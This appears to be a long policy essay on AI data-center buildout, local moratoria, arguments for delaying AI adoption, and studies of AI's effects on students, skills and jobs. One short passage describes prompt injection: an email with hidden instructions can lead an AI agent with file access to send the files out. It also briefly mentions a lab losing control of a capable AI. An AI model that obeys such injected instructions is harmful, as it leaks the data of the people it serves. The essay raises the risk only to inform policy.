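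The savings are much less certain than the emissions. They depend on companies adopting AI widely, and energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as their biggest barrier. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%, which could cancel the savings. A faster buildout brings the emissions forward but does little to train factory engineers, so it worsens the balance of emissions and savings in the near term.

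### Jobs and taxes

A data center creates many jobs during construction and few afterward, because the machines need little attention. When Meta chose Richland Parish, Louisiana, for a $10 billion data center in December 2024, state officials expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs, or one permanent job for every $20 million invested. Building faster squeezes the same amount of construction work into fewer years, so employment in a small town rises and falls more sharply.

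Tax revenue is the stronger argument for hosting a data center. Loudoun and Prince William counties in Virginia approved data centers freely and now use the taxes to fund schools, parks and social services that would otherwise have required large property tax increases, according to a local blog post, Green Risks' *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Usage Report from LBL* (2026). In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, the mayor expects a $3 billion data center to bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, or about $1,750 per resident.

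States often give up revenue to attract these projects. North Dakota exempts the Harwood project's computers and cooling systems from its 5% sales tax, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). If those purchases made up two-thirds of the $3 billion, the exemption would be worth $100 million. The state loses that money only if the company would have come anyway. But when most states offer similar exemptions, they mainly offset each other's effect on where companies build, and the companies keep the money. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is talking with lawmakers about ending her state's tax breaks (Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026)).

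### Moratoria

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to temporarily ban large new data centers. For a year, the state will not issue environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction, usually to give officials time to write rules (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026).

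On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose tighter limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, where residents rejected a proposal to require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium a week later, although nobody had applied to build a large data center there. Memphis had passed a 135-day pause in October after a proposed 18-month pause failed on a tied vote (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

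Many of the measures cap a site's power, typically at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A 25-megawatt cap would allow most ordinary data centers but block the large AI ones.

Nobody has measured whether these limits slow the total buildout or only move it. That depends on what is scarcest. If chips or transformers are scarcest, a company that can't build in Boise sends the same equipment to another town, and total computing power stays the same. If sites with approval and a grid connection are scarcest, each ban reduces the total, at least for a while. Developers have announced far more projects than they can equip, so a single town's ban probably just moves a data center. Hundreds of bans, or a few in states with plenty of power, could significantly delay the buildout.

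National Law Review points out that existing data centers are already becoming more valuable because they face less new competition. Bans on new data centers therefore help the companies that built first, including the largest cloud companies.

Moving a data center can also make the harm worse. A pause in Memphis doesn't apply to turbines in Mississippi, even though their pollution can cross the state line. If the strictest places turn data centers away, more of them may go to places with weaker rules on air and water, or to remote sites without a grid connection, where developers would burn gas. State or national rules on turbines, water and who pays for the grid would give developers less reason to move. A one-year pause is long enough to write such rules, though not to build a transmission line.

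## The argument for limiting a society's exposure to AI

Residents of a town that bans data centers can still use AI, because the models run on computers elsewhere. A country can also build a great deal of AI while restricting how its own people use it. So anyone who wants a society to be less exposed to AI has to say what that society should limit.

### Four things a society can limit

Some limits apply to building or releasing AI. New York has paused permits for large data centers, and *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how the American government briefly barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public in June 2026. Such limits may slow the development of more advanced models, but they don't stop anyone from using the models that are already available.

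Governments can also restrict how employers and public services use AI. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or personality and then treating them badly without good reason. Both bans are narrow, and neither limits how many workers a company can replace with AI.

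Other rules protect particular groups, especially children. Italy's AI law, passed in September 2025, requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. This limits children's exposure only if companies check ages and if parents sometimes refuse.

Finally, a country can try to depend less on foreign suppliers. In 2022 India launched Bhashini, a state-run AI translation service. The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026) reports that Bhashini handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages, so a pensioner can file a complaint in Odia without filling in a Hindi form. The service increases India's use of AI but reduces its reliance on foreign software.

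These limits can work against each other. A country that stops building AI but keeps using it becomes more dependent on foreign suppliers, and a country that insists on its own models needs more data centers.

### Reasons to hold back

A society that waits to adopt AI can learn from what happens elsewhere. If AI tutors turn out to harm children's reading, the harm will fall on children in the countries that tried them first, and other countries can learn from it. This works only if some countries go first, measure the harm and publish what they find. The harm must also appear quickly, and a lost skill may go unnoticed for a generation.

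Limiting exposure to AI could also preserve skills and institutions. Rodrik (2026), in *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us*, considers job losses a smaller risk than AI displacing human thought, including the thinking that produces the knowledge AI models learn from. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how such a loss could reinforce itself. People who have to compete with AI get less reward for learning a skill, so fewer of them learn it. The next generation then has fewer experts to learn from, and AI outperforms people at more tasks, which further lowers the reward for learning.

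Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but disastrous outcome. Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects individual users, but capable chatbots are only four years old, so nobody has seen how they affect a whole generation. A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. A hospital whose nurses can still work without AI has a backup when the system fails.

Fewer AI systems could also mean fewer openings for attackers. If a company lets an AI agent read its email and open its files, an attacker can send an email with hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them and send the files out. If thousands of organizations use the same model, one trick may work on all of them. These risks are a reason to be careful about what AI systems can access, but the attacks of autumn 2026 mostly used old weaknesses, such as software that nobody had updated. A hospital that avoids AI but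 neglects its updates is still an easy target.

### Premature automation

Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, thinks the main danger for many developing countries is adopting AI too early. In a Project Syndicate opinion column, *Developing economies should not rush AI automation*, Doumba (2026) calls this "premature automation". The term adapts Rodrik's "premature deindustrialization", the loss of factory jobs in developing countries before manufacturing has had time to make them richer.

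Doumba's argument is partly about jobs. AI can make up for an aging workforce in rich countries, but in Africa about 12 million young people start looking for work each year and only 3 million find formal jobs. If companies and governments automate customer support, logistics, finance and administration, they remove some of those jobs before there are new ones to replace them.

The argument also covers governments' use of AI. If a government keeps its records on paper and its payment systems don't connect, an AI system has to work from incomplete data and repeats the same mistakes across the whole country. Doumba writes that automated systems have denied benefits to people entitled to them because the registers had gaps, and that governments have introduced such systems before giving people a way to appeal. The column names no countries, so these examples are hard to check.

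He proposes that a government first digitize its records and connect its systems, then test AI in a few places and assess its effect on jobs, and only then let it make decisions on a large scale. He argues that latecomers can have an advantage because they can write rules before the technology spreads. His example is Pix, the Brazilian government's instant payment system. Pix supports his case for good public infrastructure better than his case for waiting, since Brazil succeeded by building a system.

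Some evidence suggests that many countries aren't ready for AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) rates countries' preparedness on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) reports average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. Nearly half of all countries score zero for national AI policies. However, the index doesn't show that unprepared countries suffer when they adopt AI.

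The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) is more optimistic about jobs. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. AI could also make 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries noticeably more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income ones. For every job it puts at risk, AI could therefore make about 3.6 jobs more productive in poorer countries, but only 1.3 in rich ones.

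Doumba could still be right about the jobs that matter most to him. Generative AI mainly threatens office work, and in a country where most people farm or trade informally, 4.5% of all jobs could be a large share of the formal ones. He and the World Bank agree that electricity, internet access, skills and working institutions have to come first, but they disagree about how urgently countries need to act. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says developing countries "must hurry" because AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did.

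### When waiting pays

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. A society is planning for the next 20 years. AI has a 0.7 probability of making it better off by 2 points a year and a 0.3 probability of making it worse off by 3 points a year. After three years, everyone can see which case is true, but only if somebody has adopted AI.

| Choice | Total if AI is good | Total if AI is bad | Expected score |
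| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt now, with no way back | 40 | −60 | 10 |
| Adopt now, drop it after 3 years if it is bad | 40 | −9 | 25.3 |
| Wait 3 years, adopt only if it is good | 34 | 0 | 23.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is much better than adopting AI if the society can't drop it later, because waiting scores 6 points lower in the good case and 60 points higher in the bad one. If the society can drop AI later, adopting is slightly better. With these numbers, the society should wait unless it is at least 90% sure that it could drop AI.

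A ministry can cancel an AI translation service in a month if its staff still know how to do the work. It will struggle to rehire clerks who left five years ago, and children can't repeat their school years. This supports adopting AI quickly where it is easy to undo, and more slowly in schools or where it would replace skilled staff. Widespread adoption is also easier to reverse if some people stay trained to work without AI.

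The result also depends on how long the harm takes to appear. If it takes ten years instead of three, waiting scores 14 and adopting with a way back scores 19. Waiting still beats irreversible adoption unless the harm takes almost 13 years to appear or the chance that AI is good is above about 91%. People who are nearly certain that AI will be good for their country have no reason to wait, and much of the disagreement over exposure is about that probability.

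All of this assumes that a society that waits is safe from the bad case. Suppose instead that bad AI lowers its score by s points a year through spillovers, whether or not it adopts. The score for waiting becomes 23.8 − 6s, because the loss lasts 20 years and has a probability of 0.3. Waiting then beats irreversible adoption only if s is below 2.3, or about three-quarters of what an adopter loses each year.

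### What holding back can cost

The size of s depends on the harm. It is close to zero when students lose the habit of writing their own essays, because the loss stays mostly with the people who use AI. It is much higher for cyberattacks. If a lab lost control of a very capable AI, countries that had never used it would suffer as much as the rest, so s would be 3 and waiting would score only 5.8. Limiting AI use within a country therefore does nothing to reduce the worst risk from AI. Limits on the labs that build the most capable models might reduce it, but most countries have no such labs.

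Jobs can also move to countries with fewer limits on AI. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, argues in The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts and translates between them, so companies can send professional work almost anywhere. An accountant at one of the four biggest accounting firms earns $76,000 in New York and $3,000 in Cairo. Those firms have cut their British graduate intake by up to a third since 2023 while hiring more people in India, Malaysia and the Philippines. A British rule against AI in accounting wouldn't bring those jobs back and could send more abroad.

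Poorer countries would gain from that shift, but AI could also take away other routes to growth. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* notes that countries such as South Korea grew rich by exporting manufactured goods, and that countries trying to do the same already run out of such opportunities earlier. If robots abroad make cheap labor less valuable, Bangladesh loses customers whether or not its factories use AI.

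A society that limits its exposure to AI also gives up growth and better services. *What the India AI summit taught us* (Latif, 2026) describes a program that texted 38 million Indian farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon would start. Such a program is cheap, and farmers can ignore the messages if they turn out to be wrong, so there is little reason to delay it. Frey points out that a patient in France compares an AI assistant with a doctor she could have seen, while a patient in the Sahel may have nothing to compare it with. The World Bank expects AI to help doctors diagnose patients where trained staff are scarce. The points in the example don't show that patients who die during the three-year wait get nothing from later adoption.

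The gains may also be smaller for latecomers. The Indian Express' *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down* argues that the leader's advantage compounds because AI helps to improve AI, so a follower's delay becomes a lasting gap. In the example, waiting is still better than adopting irreversibly if a latecomer receives at least 0.84 points a year, compared with the pioneers' 2. Today's latecomers would probably get most of the benefit, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public ones. That could change if the leading labs learn to prevent copying.

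Military weakness is harder to accept, because a country can't wait three years in the middle of a war. American planners used AI to choose targets in Iran at a speed that a military without it would struggle to match. A country could restrict AI in offices and schools while still buying it for its army, but an army that relies on a foreign company's AI could suddenly lose it. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recalls that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection near Crimea in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink there. Data centers can also be attacked, as when Iranian drones hit Amazon's in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which served customers from many countries.

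A country can become dependent on others by adopting AI or by refusing it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone, and the government lifted the restrictions from July 1. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, writes that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and hadn't seriously considered the effect on its allies. The suspension would have caused serious problems for a country that had built its public services around Fable, but would hardly have affected one that had never used it. Carvalho fears that AI companies could eventually punish whole countries by denying them access, with an effect like that of a national strike.

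But a country without AI may have to buy medicines, software and weapons from countries that used AI to develop them, which would weaken its bargaining position. It can avoid this by using AI without relying on any one supplier. Open-weight models help, because nobody can switch off a model that a government has already downloaded, although its maker can stop releasing new versions.

### Guilds and machines

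Societies have tried to block machines before. In early 19th-century Britain, the Luddites smashed mechanical looms that threatened their livelihoods. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent in the army, and Britain became the world's leading manufacturer. In China, craft guilds (associations of skilled workers in one trade) kept labor-saving machines out of cotton, silk and other industries until about 1900.

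*Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2017) explains why resistance to the machines failed in England but succeeded for so long in China. Skilled workers in both countries had good reason to oppose the machines, which would lower their earnings, but towns competed more strongly with each other in England. If a guild kept a machine out of one town and a nearby town used it, the nearby town sold cheaper cloth and took the first town's customers. The guild's members then lost income anyway, so resistance was no longer worthwhile. Where towns were too far apart to compete closely, a guild could block the machine and keep its customers.

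This is only one explanation, and Frey, who retells the story, notes that China's late industrialization had many causes. If Desmet and colleagues are right, a limit on AI can last only where competitors can't get around it. Distance gives almost no protection to work that can be delivered over the internet, so accounting, programming and translation are exposed to outside competition, much as English cloth was. Schools, courts and care homes serve people in person and face little foreign competition, so a society can restrict AI there for years without losing much of the work to others.

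The guilds also show the danger of waiting too long. They delayed the machines for generations, which corresponds to a score near 0, while the society in the example waits three years and scores 23.8. People who propose a delay should therefore say what evidence would end it.

The Luddites were right about their own interests. Carvalho summarizes work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who found that new technology raises wages only under certain conditions, such as when workers have bargaining power and machines help them more than replace them. A country can therefore grow rich from a machine while the people it displaces grow poorer. This is a good argument for sharing the gains through taxes, training or unemployment insurance, but a weaker one for blocking the machine. Frey thinks the countries that built AI will have to share its gains if they want their people to accept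 it. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 38% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 85% of respondents in China and 80% in India.

### Advice to countries outside the race

Most governments can't decide how fast frontier AI advances, so their choice is how to live with it. Analysts use the term "middle powers" for countries such as India, France, Japan and Britain, which have significant resources but can't match America or China. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match either country alone, but a group could keep some freedom to choose between American and Chinese technology.

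Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that the right strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. Nobody knows either yet. If progress is fast and the gap is large, America has both the means and a motive to ration access to the best models. The safest position is then to control something the leaders need, as Taiwan does with chips and the Netherlands does with the machines that make them. The analysts think such leverage is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in the most dangerous ones.

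Waiting does a country the least harm when the frontier moves slowly and the gap is small, because the country can later buy a cheap model nearly as good as the best one. The harm is greatest when progress is fast and the gap is large, since the country may no longer be able to buy access at all. Winter-Levy advises governments to gather information and keep their options open, but warns that those who wait for complete certainty may act too late. Taiwan, for example, invested in chips in the early 1980s, long before anybody could know how much they would matter.

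For poorer countries, the main constraint is money. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published in November 2026, points out that many of their governments are already deep in debt and often don't measure the full cost of AI subsidies. It recommends adopting AI through better government and business conditions instead. The rest of its title adds that these countries can't afford to sit the race out either.

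The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly advises countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local languages and needs, and try to build frontier AI only later, if at all. It also advises them to avoid becoming more dependent on any single supplier. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) give middle powers much the same advice, arguing that they can compete, and even lead, in integrating frontier AI into their governments and economies.

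Some middle powers may want their own models. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. The group would depend less on Washington, but it would add a competitor to the race, which increases the danger in most of the race models. ECFR's *Capability club* recommends that European countries take a cheaper first step by securing guaranteed access to existing models and then sharing research costs with partners.

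None of these analysts recommends staying away from AI, and even Doumba wants to delay only the automation that governments aren't ready for. A government that tests AI in a few districts, keeps its own records and trained staff, and can switch suppliers comes close to the best row of the example, where a government adopts early and can still change its mind. It needs skilled people to run those tests and has to be willing to cancel a popular program that fails. Many governments that could benefit most from AI have too few skilled people, which is the best reason for them to begin with the uses that are easiest to undo.

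## What studies show where AI use was restricted, delayed or heavy

No country has shut AI out, so nobody can compare a society that has AI with one that doesn't. Researchers have instead studied a month when Italy lost access to ChatGPT, schools and professions where some people use AI heavily, and trials that gave AI to a randomly chosen half of a group. Most of these studies cover weeks or months, and several used chatbots much weaker than today's.

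### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. It restored the service on April 28 after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. The ban makes a good natural experiment because almost nobody expected it and the regulator's reasons were unrelated to AI's effect on work.

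Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, tracked more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with programmers in Austria, France and Spain over the four workdays before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to do productive work on the first two workdays of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced programmers resolved fewer bug reports and requests. One explanation for the beginners' gains is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, which beginners had trouble spotting. It may also have distracted them.

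This paper replaces an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported a much larger effect, with output falling by about 50% for two workdays and then recovering.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over four months, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT lowered programmers' productivity by 6.4%, and beginners lost the most, the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's result. The longer period allows time for effects on slow projects to appear, but also for other differences between the countries to affect the results. The paper also reports that programmers acquired 8.4% fewer skills during the ban. It counts a skill as acquired when someone starts using a new programming language, so a person who has ChatGPT write the code would count as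 having learned.

The ban was easy to get around. Searches for software that hides a user's location jumped within days, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot kept working throughout. Both studies therefore measure the effects of losing easy access to one tool, and a complete ban on AI would probably have had larger effects.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could help with most lost about 9% of their stock market value relative to less exposed companies. Smaller and newer companies lost more. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, possibly because the ban protected large companies from smaller rivals. The affected shares didn't recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, so the 9% may reflect investors' fear of further regulation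 more than lost work.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. This is more direct evidence that people got less done without ChatGPT, but it covers only one profession for one month, when the product was four months old. A similar ban would reduce output more in a country that had since reorganized its offices around AI.

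### Limits that people get around

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether scientists there used it anyway. They trained a program to recognize words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and ran it on the summaries of new scientific papers. By August 2023, about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the countries without official access.

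When Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was still higher where OpenAI blocked access. This suggests that scientists' need for help with English doesn't fully explain the difference. Word choice is an imperfect sign of AI use, and scientists are better than most people at getting around a block. Still, a country can formally restrict a tool without reducing how much its people use it.

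School limits have the same weakness. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in its schools in December 2022, and New York City followed soon after. By August 2023, both were moving toward allowing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). Both tightened their rules again in September 2026. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that New York's one-year moratorium covers AI tools for pupils through eighth grade, about 600,000 children. Los Angeles barred generative AI on school-issued devices for the school year, according to States Newsroom's *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (2026).

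These bans are too new to have results. Any results will show only the effect of removing AI from classrooms, because students can still use it at home, where they do much of the work that AI could do for them.

Phone bans are the closest thing to a school limit on AI that researchers have evaluated. A May 2026 study compared schools that made students lock their phones in pouches all day with schools that didn't. Location data and teachers' answers confirmed that phone use fell, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. But the average effect on test scores was "consistently close to zero", according to the Washington Post's *School cellphone bans don’t affect test scores or attendance, study finds* (2026). An earlier study, covered in Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025), found that bans can raise scores. The comparison with AI is loose, because a phone mainly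 distracts students while a chatbot can do their assignments, but the 2026 study shows that schools can enforce a limit and still see little improvement in learning.

### What happens to students

The best evidence that AI can harm learning comes from a trial in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned about 1,000 high school students to practice mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a tutoring version or without AI. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the tutoring version gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving the solution.

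*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. When students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this loss. Students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", so their practice scores were a poor guide to what they had learned.

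The exam came right after the practice session, so the trial doesn't show whether the loss lasts. The researchers had also loaded the practice problems into the chatbot, which made it unusually easy to get answers.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 students at an American college had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterward, that half averaged 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 percentage points, though this gap was not quite statistically significant.

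Researchers often express such gains in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. The immediate gain was 0.28 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. On the five-question tests, that was only about a third of a question. Students with AI also broke the test rules more often, and excluding students who broke them lowers the estimate to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD.

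The way students used AI may explain why the two trials differ. Chat records show that most of the college students who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% used it purely to do the work for them. That 9% handed in the best essays during the session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write without AI. The students chose how to use AI, so this comparison isn't randomized. Contractor and Reyes also fixed the study time. A student at home who finishes an essay in half the time can stop and learn less, even if each minute with AI is more productive.

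Teachers can steer students toward more useful ways of using AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice problems, role-playing exercises and coaches that ask questions. A random set of classes got the tools immediately and the rest got them a term later. The tools raised scores on supervised exams by 0.26 SD in a comparison of whole classes and by 0.32 SD in a comparison of students.

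The trial had few classes, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.51 SD for the class comparison. Nearly all the courses were in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Li and colleagues couldn't tell which of the tools worked. Attendance and other signs of engagement didn't improve.

The most alarming results come from schools where nobody guided pupils' use of AI. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. About 80% were using AI by June 2025. The study compared pupils' results before and after they started using AI with the results of pupils who never used it.

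Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64. Their scores on monthly exams, taken without AI, were 20% lower. Scores fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam, though the full drop took about two years to appear. Most of the loss came from the 81% of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously fast and got high marks for it. AI users who spent as much time on homework as non-users lost little.

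A World Bank commentary, *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, says that unguided use on this scale could outweigh the gains from carefully designed programs. The worry is reasonable, but the figures are hard to believe. The monthly exam loss equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil to the bottom tenth of the county. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging many subjects makes the spread of scores look small, and that the loss is about half as large on the usual scale, but that would still be very large.

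Pupils also chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves in a June 2025 survey. A pupil who was losing interest in school might have started using AI for that reason, in which case AI may not have caused the fall in grades. A simple check would be to compare the county's average scores with those of similar counties with fewer AI users. If most pupils lost this much, the county should have fallen well behind.

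American data show no comparable loss. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) uses the drop in ChatGPT traffic during summer holidays to identify where students rely on it most for school. Test scores in those places were no better or worse than elsewhere, for strong and weak students alike. Roughly 80% of American high school students said they used AI by early 2025, so a loss as large as the one in China should have been visible. A smaller loss might not show up, because the study compares averages for whole states and metropolitan areas, mostly in 2023 and 2024.

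The evidence is strongest that students learn less when AI does the exercises for them, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is bad for learning in general. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments and found that AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, nearly twice the median effect of educational programs.

### What happens to skills at work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% on a later quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was on finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check AI's work. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial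 reason to exaggerate this result.

Larger trials had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, describes trials with 1,222 people in total in which AI improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

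Studies in which people choose whether to use AI also link its use to weaker skills, but they are weaker evidence that AI is the cause. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but people who struggle may be more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had taken part in elite contests. Perhaps only people who use AI to practice, and not to replace practice, get good enough to qualify for these contests, which forbid AI.

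AI use may be safer for experienced workers. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without AI, but not the work of junior ones. People who already know what a good draft looks like can learn from the AI's drafts, while beginners may simply accept them.

The best-known warning about AI's effect on experienced workers comes from medicine. A 2025 study in four Polish centers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centers introduced software that highlights suspicious spots. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

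If AI caused this drop, the doctors became about a fifth less able to find growths that matter to patients. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so the patients or the workload may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

In a more direct test, a Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

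| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more while they had AI. Afterward, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The trial had no control group either, was too small to rule out a modest loss or gain, and measured a slightly different outcome from the Polish study. So the claim that AI quickly erodes doctors' skills currently rests on one worrying result, which this trial did not confirm.

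### What happens to jobs

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including programmers, teachers and accountants, to official records of their earnings and hours. It found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation through 2024, and it ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time.

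American data give more reason to worry about beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large payroll company. From late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after adjusting for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. AI may not explain the whole decline, because software companies had overhired during the pandemic and interest rates were rising in the same period.

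The two results are compatible if companies stop hiring beginners before they cut anyone's pay. Both studies end by 2025 and mostly concern chatbots, so newer and more capable AI could have larger effects. The evidence since then is mostly about single companies. The law firm Clifford Chance cut a tenth of its business services staff in London, citing AI, and moved work to cheaper offices in India, according to The Korea Times. A firm can have good reasons to move work to India without AI, so Clifford Chance's explanation doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts.

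If companies hire fewer beginners, they will have fewer experienced workers later, which is the first step in the loss of expertise that Carvalho describes. A study of jobs alone would not show this for years, because today's experienced workers trained before AI.

None of these studies tests whether limiting AI would save the jobs. To test that, researchers would need a place that restricted AI at work long enough to affect hiring, but Italy's ban lasted four weeks.

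### What people gain from using AI

Trials of single tasks often show large gains. Bonabi and colleagues summarize research in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a set task about 56% faster in one controlled experiment and completed 26% more tasks in a trial inside companies. The 3% saving in Denmark is smaller partly because a job includes meetings, checking and other work that a chatbot doesn't speed up. A country that held back would therefore give up less than the task trials suggest, at least at first. Gains could grow as companies reorganize, as happened with electricity.

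The learning gains matter most where teachers are scarce. In Nigeria, a randomized trial with more than 1,000 secondary school students found that after-school sessions with Microsoft's Copilot raised English scores by over 0.2 standard deviations. This counts against a blanket delay in poorer countries. It is also consistent with Doumba's advice to start with small tests, because the students used AI in an organized program with teachers guiding them.

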